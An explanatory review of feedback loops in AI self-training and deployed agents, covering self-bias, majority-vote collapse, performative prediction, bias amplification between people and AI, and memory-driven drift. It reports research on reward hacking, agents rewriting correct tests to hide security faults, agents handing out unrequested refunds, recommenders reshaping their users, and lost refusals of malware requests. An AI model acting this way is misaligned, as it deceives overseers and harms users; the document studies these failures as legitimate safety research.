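Errors are harder to notice when the learner and the evaluator are the same model. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured "self-bias", a model's tendency to score its own output higher than an outside measure does. It tested six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics, and found self-bias in all six. Repeated self-refinement made the text more fluent but increased the bias. Larger models showed less bias, and accurate outside feedback reduced it. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models.

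Chen, Wang and Qu describe a later experiment called Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times without outside information. Informational change per round fell by 55% as the revisions increasingly restated what was already there. A single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

Some training methods use the model's confidence as its reward. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence then gets a higher reward than a right answer given with 60%, so training reinforces the model's most confident mistakes.

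Tests that a model writes for itself can repeat its mistakes, even though a computer runs them. If a coding agent wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, its calendar program will give 2100 a 29 February, its test will expect one, and the program will pass. Reflexion, an early system that wrote its own tests, was tried on a set of Python problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that its tests had a false-positive rate of 16.3%, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies but kept easy tests that they could still pass.

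Training the evaluator can make this worse. *Sci-CoE* (2026) analyses a system in which one part solves scientific problems and another writes checks. If the part that writes checks earns a reward whenever a solution passes, it can earn that reward by checking only the format. Almost every solution then passes, whether or not the science is right, so the solver learns nothing from the result.

### Training towards the majority answer

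A majority vote is another form of self-assessment. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the most common answer. Suppose that on six of ten questions the model is right 60% of the time. On the other four, it is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Its mean accuracy is

(6 × 60% + 4 × 40%)/10 = 52%

If training makes the model always give its majority answer, it gets six questions right every time and four wrong every time. Mean accuracy rises to 60%. The share of attempts that match the majority, which the training rewards, rises from 60% to 100%.

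After training, the learner gets those four questions wrong every time, however many attempts it makes. Before training, eight attempts at one of them would have included a right answer 98% of the time (1 − 0.6⁸), and a good checker could have picked it out.

Real training moves in smaller steps. If the model learns to reproduce the winner of a three-way vote, an answer's share goes from x to 3x² − 2x³ each round. A 60% share grows to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and then 97%. At first, its lead over an even split grows by nearly half each round. The growth is the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong. If six of the ten questions had been of the harder kind, accuracy would have fallen from 48% to 40%.

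This arithmetic treats every question separately. A real model can learn something from one question that helps with another, so voting might also correct some of the four errors. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on mathematics in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At first, training on the model's own majority answers worked about as well as training on the correct ones. With longer training, the model learned to give consistent answers instead of right ones, and its accuracy collapsed. The early success shows that a vote can carry useful information, but nobody can tell from the votes alone how many rounds of training are safe.

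### Question writers and solvers that share mistakes

A learner can also write its own questions. In *False Frontiers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Dr. Zero, a system in which one copy of a model reads a document and writes a question with an answer. Another copy, the solver, learns to find that answer by searching. The experiment ran for three rounds, using Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights.

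The question writer's reward depends on how many of the solver's five attempts match the writer's answer. If k attempts match, the writer earns (5 − k)/4 points for k from 1 to 4, and nothing if all or none match. The rule is meant to favour hard but solvable questions, but it can also reward mistakes that the writer and solver share, because a wrong answer earns nothing if the solver never gives it and a full point if the solver gives it once in five attempts.

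After training, the team measured the effect by having a separate model, GPT-6 Astra, compare the saved answers with the source documents. The question writer and solver agreed on the same wrong answer in 0.4% of cases for the smaller model and 0.3% for the larger in the first round, rising to 6.1% and 8.8% by the third. These rates grew about 15-fold and 29-fold in two rounds, but we can't tell from three averages how much of the growth came from a gain above 1 and how much from fresh errors. GPT-6 Astra is also a language model and may have made mistakes, but its judgements never affected the training.

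Accuracy on 1,325 outside questions still improved slightly, from 38.4% to 40.0% for the smaller model and from 40.9% to 42.8% for the larger. As in the majority-vote example, average accuracy and shared error both rose.

Chen, Li and colleagues tried two remedies. The first had the same model answer every question six times, three with the document and three without, and dropped the question unless the two majorities agreed. This reduced false agreement only to 5.7% and 7.2%. The second split the documents into two groups and had a solver trained on one group score the questions from the other. False agreement fell to 3.0% and 3.7%, and accuracy on the outside questions reached 48.8% and 51.2%.

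A separate solver trained on the same documents gave almost no benefit, with false agreement at 6.4% and 8.7%. The evaluator's independence therefore depended on what it had learned from. Even the better remedy doesn't remove mistakes that both solvers inherited from their original training. Using another company's model may not remove them either. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites evidence that wrong answers which fool one language-model judge also fool judges from other model families.

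### Code review that stops filtering

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) compared several ways of selecting programs for self-training. They trained four code models, with 1.1 to 7 billion weights, for five rounds each. In every round, the model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 selected from them. Some runs had no review. Others used fixed outside checks, such as whether the program compiled. In the rest, the model scored its own programs and kept the top quarter.

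The self-review came to approve programs whether or not they worked. In the clearest case, the model scored its own programs higher while solving fewer of the benchmark problems correctly. By the fifth round, only 32.0% of the programs that one model, Qwen2.5-Coder, had approved would run, compared with 33.4% with no review and 89.8% with the compile check.

Song and colleagues explain why such a review has no effect. If the model writes program c with probability p(c) and the reviewer accepts it with probability r(c), the next version trains on

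q(c) = p(c)·r(c)/Σ p(c′)·r(c′)

where the sum covers every program the model might write. If r has the same value for all of them, it cancels out and q(c) = p(c). The review then changes nothing, however high its scores are.

They also show when an AI reviewer is a safe substitute for a human one. If the two reviewers' acceptance probabilities never differ by more than ε, and the human would accept at least a share z of the model's output, the two resulting sets of training data differ by at most 2ε/z, on a scale from 0 to 2. With ε = 5 percentage points and z = 50%, the bound is 0.2. A small disagreement matters more as the model gets worse. If the code deteriorates until the human would accept only 10%, the bound rises to 1.

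The benchmark results support outside checks less strongly than this theory suggests. Every method left every model worse than it started. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 37.2% before self-training. After five rounds it solved 4.3% without review, 9.8% with the compile check and 12.2% with self-review. Self-review also worked best for two of the other three models. On MBPP+, a second set of problems, two of the four models did best with no review.

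Song and colleagues conclude that stable self-training needs outside verification. Their experiment tests that claim only weakly. The outside checks covered only whether a program compiled, how long it was and how repetitive it was, so a program could pass all three and still give the wrong answer.

A system can also make its evaluator more lenient by rewriting the scoring rules. Pu and colleagues cite *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang et al., 2026) for the risk that graders become more permissive without any gain in ability. One safeguard is to score the old version again under the new rules. Suppose an agent's pass rate rises from 60% to 70% after the rules change. If the previous version also gets 70% under the new rules, the agent hasn't improved.

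### A ranking of evaluators

Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators by how reliable their scores are. They found that self-improvement tends to work best with the most reliable evaluators, although they describe this as a qualitative pattern in the literature rather than a measured law.

| Evaluator | Examples | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
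| Running the output | Tests, compiler | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Learned judge | Reward model, language model as grader | Errors the judge would make itself, and tricks that raise its score |
| Self-assessment | Confidence, majority vote | Mistakes the model makes consistently |

The evaluators near the top are more reliable but apply to fewer tasks. This ranking supports the main reply to worries about self-training: mathematics and programming have good outside checks. A system that learns to prove theorems can practise on its own proofs indefinitely, because a proof checker won't accept a false one. Google's AlphaEvolve, which writes programs and keeps those that score best when run, found faster methods for multiplying matrices and improved scheduling in the company's data centres.

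The reply is strong for proofs but weaker for code, where the result depends on the tests. Pu and colleagues report an experiment with mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent, in which the program's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed its behaviour. Tests selected by an automated search rejected 59.9% of them, but also wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left its behaviour unchanged.

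Even better tests that remove most errors can slowly amplify the rest, unless someone adds a test for them. Suppose a learner trained on revisions that passed the second set of tests, and one kind of fault always got through. Only 96% of good revisions would pass, so the odds of the fault would grow by a factor of 1/0.96, or about 1.04, per round. They would double in 17 rounds, which is three and a half days at five hours a round.

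*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* found training examples in which the model had reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. A check on only the final answer accepts these examples, and the learner then practises a method that may fail on other problems.

### Where nothing can check the answer

Many tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. No program can establish whether an essay is insightful or a research question is worth asking, so developers have to rely on people, learned judges or the model itself.

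Self-improvement can favour the qualities that are easiest to improve, as it does in translation. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study in which nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. They improved faithfulness to the original meaning less, and less consistently. A reader who doesn't know the original language would notice the better style but not that meaning was missing.

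Judging research plans is similarly hard. SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had rated for soundness, found that twelve leading models were generally too optimistic. A learner that trained on proposals its own judge rated highly could produce more of the unsound proposals that the judge overrates. Running the experiments would expose some of these proposals as unsound, but only after the learner had chosen which experiments to run.

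Developers can narrow the problem by using programs to check parts of an answer, such as whether a summary quotes its source correctly or a letter stays within a word limit. Models are also better at correcting themselves on explicit requirements like these than on open-ended reasoning. The unchecked parts still depend on a weaker evaluator, and user approval, the obvious outside signal for them, is also a proxy reward.

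The single check in Mirror Loop suggests that outside information can help without covering every answer. But according to Chen, Wang and Qu, nobody has yet established how little is enough.

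## What happens when a learner changes the people it learns from?

People can correct a learner only if their judgement stays independent of it. An assistant that trains on its users' reactions also influences what those users believe and expect, so their later reactions partly reflect the assistant's own influence. This differs from selective observation, in which the learner never sees some outcomes, because here the learner changes the outcomes.

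### When a prediction changes what it predicts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of models that change the data they are next trained on. In one example, a bank judges an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

Suppose 10% of a group of a bank's borrowers would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the rate enough to add half a point of defaults. When the bank's model predicts that 10% will default, 15% do. After retraining, it predicts 15% and 17.5% default, and so on until the prediction and the default rate both settle at 20%. The bank's records then show no error, although its predictions cause half the defaults.

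In the gain model, the bias is the prediction minus 10%, g is 0.5 and s is 5 points, so the final bias is 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 points. If each point of predicted risk added 1.1 points of defaults instead of 0.5, successive retrainings would raise the prediction from 10% to 21%, 33% and 46%, and it would reach 100% at the seventh retraining.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where

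- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit;
- β is the smoothness of the loss (the error score that training minimises), meaning how much its slope can change when the data or the model shift by one unit;
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning how sharply it curves upwards around its lowest point. A sharper curve holds the best model more firmly in place.

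Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper bound on the loop gain. For the loan model, trained on squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the actual gain.

Above the threshold, retraining may still settle, but it isn't guaranteed to. Predictions can also swing back and forth instead of moving further and further in one direction. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so the retrained model's predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app could behave like this if its warning of a jam sent so many drivers elsewhere that the road stayed clear.

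The theorem doesn't directly cover large neural networks, whose losses are generally not strongly convex. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee disappears if any of the three conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that old data can help, as it can with model collapse, because retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier versions.

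### Why a stable model can be a bad one

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) compare this to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and feel reassured. They construct a case in which retraining converges on the worst possible model.

Their model can be reduced to one adjustable number, θ. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, which satisfies the condition, a model with θ = 1 has a loss of −0.30, where lower is better. On the data this model produced, θ = 0.8 would have a loss of −0.32, so retraining selects it. But the data then shift in response to the new model, and its loss rises to −0.19. Each later retraining also lowers the loss on the data available at the time but raises it once the data shift, so θ and the loss both approach 0, the highest the loss can be.

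People may not want even the model with the lowest possible loss. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast influences a biased coin. Suppose the coin would land heads 70% of the time after a neutral forecast of 50%, and each 10 percentage points added to the forecast raises the real chance of heads by 2. Retraining settles on an accurate forecast of 75%. A forecast of 83% has a lower squared error, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

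### How a learner can be rewarded for changing its users

A learner can also make people more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning more about its readers, or by changing who they are and what they like so that they become easier to predict.

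A learner may not act on that incentive. If each update considers only the current click, training ignores how a recommendation affects later readers. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden and tested what could reveal it.

In one test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next turn. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 on the current turn and lowers it by 1 on the next. With ordinary training, learners kept guessing close to zero.

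The team then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often adopted the trick. Learners that happened to guess high scored better later, so the outer loop copied them, even though nobody had changed the scoring rule. In a second test, a standard method called Q-learning favoured future reward in three of five runs without an outer loop, although the experimenters had set it to value only immediate reward.

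They also simulated a news recommender. Recommending an article raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. These rules guaranteed some drift, but the outer loop made the audience and its interests change faster, and it made the interests change further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of reader. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with the outer loop caused more drift only when accuracy was above 60%, so tests on weak models might miss the problem.

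One remedy is to move each learner between separate groups of users, so that it doesn't benefit from changing any one group. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender.

A company that tries several versions of a model on live users and keeps the best one is also running an outer loop. If each version keeps the same users throughout a long trial, one could win by making its users easier to please. This is an inference from toy simulations, but there is evidence that assistants can change users in ways that would raise the assistants' scores. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbot answers made people less willing to repair conflicts with others and increased their trust in, preference for and dependence on the AI. Training on user approval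 can reward such answers, as it did in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of 2025, and users who become more dependent may give approval more easily.

### What people learn from a biased AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants that measured how a bias passes from people to an AI and back. In the main task, people saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

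Fifty people did the task, and the experimenters trained a neural network on their 5,000 answers. A new group of 50 did the task first alone, then with the network's answer shown after each of their own. For comparison, another chain used people in place of the network. The table shows how often each judged a set "more sad".

| Step | Chain with an AI | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
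| AI or people trained on the first group's answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New group, working alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Same group, shown the trained AI's or people's answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row counts only the answers people gave before seeing the other answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying. With the AI, the figure rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the sixth. In the human chain, the small difference from the group's starting level wasn't statistically significant.

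People also changed their answer in 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them, but in only 11% when another person did. Part of the AI's greater influence came from being labelled as an AI. The share judged "more sad" by the last block reached only 55.3% when the experimenters presented the AI's answers as a person's, and 54.6% when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

The network amplified the bias because its training data were noisy. The first group's answers were right only 63% of the time. A network trained on nearly perfect answers with the same 3-point bias reproduced that bias without amplifying it, while one trained on random answers with the same bias classified every set as sad. The same effect made a classifier label every ambiguous photograph "nurse".

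These figures give a rough estimate of the gain. The network multiplied the bias by about 5, from 3.1 points to 15.3. The new group then took on 6.4 points, or about 42% of the network's bias, so the gain was about 5 × 0.42, or 2.1. With the nearly perfect answers, the network wouldn't have amplified the bias, and if people had still taken on 42% of it, the gain would have been 0.42. Better training data could therefore make the bias shrink instead of grow in this kind of loop.

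But nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers, so a gain of 2.1 per cycle is an extrapolation. That gain can't continue for long anyway, because a network that already classifies 65% of the sets as sad can add at most 35 percentage points. People may also resist an extreme bias. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which participants adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased AI almost exactly, but resisted when the bias was extreme and obvious. They conclude that biases passed to people return through training data and compound in each new model, but they cite no measurement of the complete loop.

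An accurate AI instead made people more accurate. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. With an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With one that overestimated by about 25 points, their bias rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they took on only about 8% of its bias in 30 trials. The two algorithms had equally strong effects by Glickman and Sharot's measures, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

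In another experiment, Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produced white men in 85% of its images of financial managers. After seeing some of these images, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot replicated this result in a follow-up experiment, but they don't know how long such effects last.

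### The lock-in model

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and N − 1 users trying to estimate an unknown number over an unlimited series of rounds. In each round, every user takes a new, noisy measurement and consults the AI, while the AI learns from the users' current beliefs. Each belief consists of an estimate and a level of confidence, and more confident beliefs carry more weight.

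The AI multiplies each user's confidence by a trust value λ₁, and each user multiplies the AI's confidence by λ₂. A value of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. Both sides wrongly treat the other's belief as independent evidence, so when a user's opinion comes back as part of the AI's answer, the user counts it as confirmation.

Suppose every user's confidence rises by one unit. The AI adds λ₁ units for each user, or (N − 1)λ₁ in total. Each user then adds λ₂ times that amount, so the original unit returns as

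(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

This is the gain for one return trip, which takes two rounds. Qiu and colleagues prove that the shared estimate converges on the truth if the gain is 1 or less. If the gain is above 1, the group becomes more and more certain of a false value.

With N = 101 and both trust values at 0.1, the gain is exactly 1. Raising both trust values to 0.11 increases the gain to 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, even though each side still divides the other's confidence by about nine. At that gain, the recycled confidence grows about 14,000-fold over 50 return trips, while each user takes only 100 measurements.

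The model includes users' other sources of information, but this evidence accumulates steadily while the recycled confidence grows exponentially. A limitation of the model is that its users never notice when their own measurements keep contradicting the AI. If noticing made them trust the AI less, enough to bring λ₂ below about 0.09, the gain would drop below 1.

The false value may also be very close to the truth. With trust values of 0.11, about 85% of the weight in the final estimate comes from the first 20 rounds. Averaging 100 people's measurements over those rounds cancels most of the random error. If a single measurement is typically off by 10 units, the group's locked-in estimate would typically be off by only 0.2 or 0.3. Lock-in does more harm if the early evidence is misleading, or if the truth later changes, as it did in March's simulation.

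In this model, every additional user also raises the gain, so Qiu and colleagues call the threshold a relatively weak condition. But with a million users and trust values of 0.1, the gain would be about 10,000, which is hard to believe. They acknowledge that people tend to reduce their trust as a group grows, and that a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the gain would equal λ₂ for a group of any size. Lock-in would then require users to trust the AI more than themselves. The result therefore depends on how much more confident an AI becomes when it learns from more people, which Qiu and colleagues assume rather than measure.

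### Evidence from simulations and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the exchange in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people with opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum and an authority that read and summarised all their opinions. The simulated people repeatedly consulted this authority and updated their views according to an assigned level of trust.

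On all four questions tested, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. In the case reported in most detail, they began in two opposing camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. But the experimenters told the agents to consult the authority and gave them no new evidence to weigh against it. The same model also played every role, so its own preferences may have shifted the opinions in a particular direction, as in iterated learning.

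For evidence from real users, the team analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in the users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

On these sensitive subjects, diversity fell overall among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. Across all subjects, diversity fell in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may rise because users learn to take advantage of the models' versatility.

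They found more support for lock-in around the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches. For one switch, the evidence was weaker on other measures, one of which pointed towards greater diversity. An analysis of the most active 1% of users also linked version changes to lower diversity on all six measures, but only two results were significant.

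This method assumes that everything else changes smoothly around each switch. That is doubtful, because a new version may also differ in abilities and style, which could immediately change what people use it for. A sudden change in users' messages therefore wouldn't show that the model had learned from users and passed their own ideas back to them. People can also discuss fewer topics without believing anything false. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as early-stage and call for randomised experiments. Qiu and He have since worked on *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which concerns identifying users' hidden biases in their interactions with AI.

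Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for AI influence on Metaculus, a forecasting website. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the crowd's forecasts from before the launch with those from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the answers that language models give, but it had also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for the shift towards actual outcomes, he estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' answers, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

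That result is compatible with no influence or a modest one, and the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its estimate. These forecasters also had little reason to defer to the models, which were less accurate than they were. Spiro generated the answers with models released well after early 2023, so those answers may differ from ChatGPT's answers at the time.

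## Can a deployed system amplify a bias without retraining?

An AI agent can learn from its users' reactions even if nobody retrains it. Its weights stay fixed, but it saves text or code after one task and loads it before the next. It may save notes on what worked, records of past cases, small programs it wrote as tools, or edits to its own instructions. A bias can build up in this saved material much as it can in training data.

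### A service agent that learns to give refunds

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service agent that comes to offer refunds nobody asked for. The agent stores each answer it gives and the rating it receives. Before answering the next customer, it retrieves similar cases and the share of good ratings each kind of action earned. Customers like refunds, so refunds earn good ratings and the agent gives more of them. In one example, a customer asks only about the exchange policy and gets a refund. The agent has read its records correctly, but the rating is a proxy reward that ignores what refunds cost the company.

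How quickly refunds take over depends on how the agent uses its records. Suppose refunds earn a good rating 95% of the time and explanations 60%, and the memory starts with one successful refund and nine successful explanations. If the agent chooses each action in proportion to its stored successes, it behaves like the police urn, and refunds make up half of the stored successes after roughly 1,000 conversations. If it always picks the action with the higher success rate, both actions start at 100%, and it switches to refunds as soon as one explanation earns a poor rating, probably within a few conversations.

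Pan, Jones and colleagues described a similar loop in 2024, in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. Their example is an agent that tries to increase engagement on Twitter. It puts its earlier posts back into its context and makes them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. That loop can run within a single context, and stored memory lets the same behaviour carry over to new conversations.

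### What accumulated strategies did to a coding agent

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past work into a memory of strategies for later tasks. They ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on ordinary software problems. On a set of 50 such problems, the memory raised its success rate from 46% to 60%.

They then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. The model refused 159 (99.4%) without the strategies and 87 (54.4%) with the strategies in its prompt. The attack success rate, the share of requests that produced malicious code, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

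The weights didn't change, so the added text must have caused the difference. But the two prompts differed in more than the strategies. The first only described the model as a helpful coding assistant, while the second also included an instruction to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the task. That instruction, or the length of the text, could have weakened refusals whatever the strategies contained. A run with the same instruction and unrelated text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

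The experiment also didn't measure a gain. The agent's answers to the harmful requests never entered its memory, so complying with one request couldn't make it more likely to comply with the next. In the gain model, the fall in refusals is fresh bias (s) that the agent picked up while learning to fix bugs. A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether further rounds would add more.

### Forty prepared cases and a hundred simulated rounds

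To test the refund problem directly, the team wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model records of three successes and three failures, and then a new request. The records favoured an action that had pleased earlier users but was wrong for the current user.

None of the seven models tested made a harmful choice without memory, but with memory they did so in an average of 68% of cases in one run, ranging from 35% for GPT-5 to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's summary that models such as GPT-5 chose badly in over 60% of cases therefore doesn't hold for GPT-5. Another language model scored the answers, and human judges disagreed with it on at most two cases per model.

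Harmful choices were most common in service (90%) and least common in finance (31%). Shao and colleagues suspect that high stakes trigger a model's safety training. When a user with a gunshot wound to the chest asked whether to go to hospital, Claude 4 Sonnet told them to call emergency services, although earlier users had rated such advice poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. High stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the models still chose badly in 71% of the medical cases.

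The comparison without memory shows that the memory changed these models' choices. But the researchers wrote the memory records themselves, and the service agent's instructions defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The cases show how a model uses a slanted memory, but not how often an agent would produce one.

In a separate simulation, the memory started empty and built up over 100 rounds. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, played both the customers and the service agent, and an evaluator rated each answer. The team tested the agent with ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. This looks more like an agent switching to a new best-rated action than a bias growing by a steady percentage.

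However, ten requests is a small sample, and the ratings didn't come from real customers. The evaluator's published instructions are for a sales case, and they allow a high score only if the seller lies about the product. If the instructions for the service case were similarly slanted, the agent learned what the experiment was set up to teach it, and it might have learned something else from real customers.

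### Tools, workflows and weights

A tool that an agent writes for itself can carry a flaw from one task to the next. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first writes a tool that unpacks an archive, then is given an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. On average, the models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The tool was flawed in about half of these cases, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. These results show that flaws can persist, but not that reuse makes them worse, because there are no figures for agents that wrote new code for the second task.

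An agent can also revise its own procedure. A system called AFlow searched for the sequence of steps that solved the most programming problems, and ended up writing three answers and picking one. Its success rate rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but the share of requests for malicious code that it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that picks an answer could favour more detailed ones, which for these requests could mean more complete malware.

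For comparison, Shao and colleagues tested models that retrain themselves. In Absolute Zero, one model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from results that a computer checks. Safety fell in all four versions tested, although the team found nothing harmful in the training data they examined. In the 7-billion-weight coding version, refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6%. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden change in the refund simulation.

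Ordinary fine-tuning on the problems this model had solved correctly reduced its safety more than self-training did. Its share of safe replies to a standard set of harmful requests fell from 70.5% to 52.25% after fine-tuning, and to 63.5% after self-training. The loss of refusals therefore looks like a side effect of intensive training on a narrow skill, and it doesn't require a self-amplifying bias.

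The team tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They instructed the agents with memory to use their notes only for reference and to decide independently. They instructed AFlow's selection step to avoid unsafe answers, and they gave a self-trained model further training on 1,000 examples of safe behaviour.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
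| SE-Agent's strategies | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Records in the 40 cases | Harmful choices, average of all runs | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| AFlow's procedure | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Absolute Zero's weights (7 billion, general version) | Safe replies to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

Every remedy helped, but none restored the original behaviour. The warning about notes didn't reduce SE-Agent's success on software problems, but it recovered only 12.5 of the 45 points lost from its refusal rate.

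### Whether the drift continues

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of an agent's experience with the effect of its own notes on that experience. Models first repaired software tests that were out of date. They then met a correct test that had caught a serious fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. After ten repair sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the correct test to hide the fault in 82.3% of cases when it had its own notes, 0.8% when it had a full transcript of those sessions, and 3.2% when it had no memory. The transcript contained the same experience, so the damage came from condensing it into a rule such as "when a test disagrees, update the test".

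Most of that effect appeared early, as a note from a single session led to hidden faults in 54.2% of cases. Transcripts did cause harm in another experiment, where users told the agent during minor chores to stop asking for confirmation. Transcripts of those chores raised the rate of unsafe actions in high-stakes tasks from under 1% to between 10% and 60% for two Claude models, and notes usually raised it further.

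More capable models weren't consistently safer. Liang and colleagues also used a benchmark whose tests a model can pass only by cheating. Notes from the repair sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk grows with the amount stored. They saved the memory of simulated office assistants after every 200 interactions and gave each saved version the same 40 requests. Repeating the requests matters because changes in what an agent is given can also raise violations. In a trial on emails from Enron, an energy company heading for collapse, violations rose even for an agent without memory because the emails became more sensitive.

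When the requests stayed the same, violations caused by memory generally rose as the memory grew. A typical violation was giving one patient's details to another. In two invented offices, the rate reached 30–50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 10–20% for one that kept only recent exchanges. The researchers picked requests likely to cause trouble, so these figures aren't estimates of everyday failure rates.

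Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, where agents keep their notes in plain files. Each agent had a note describing an unsafe routine, and only the amount of unrelated material around it changed. Adding up to 20,000 tokens of this material increased leaks of passwords and other credentials in all seven combinations of model and platform. This makes it more plausible that the length of SE-Agent's notes contributed to its loss of refusals. But in both settings, the answers to the test requests never entered the memory, so neither result shows that errors produced further errors.

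*MemEvoBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback. Its agents began with misleading memories. Without biased feedback, their average attack success rate showed no clear trend over three rounds (75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%). When users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose each round, from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%.

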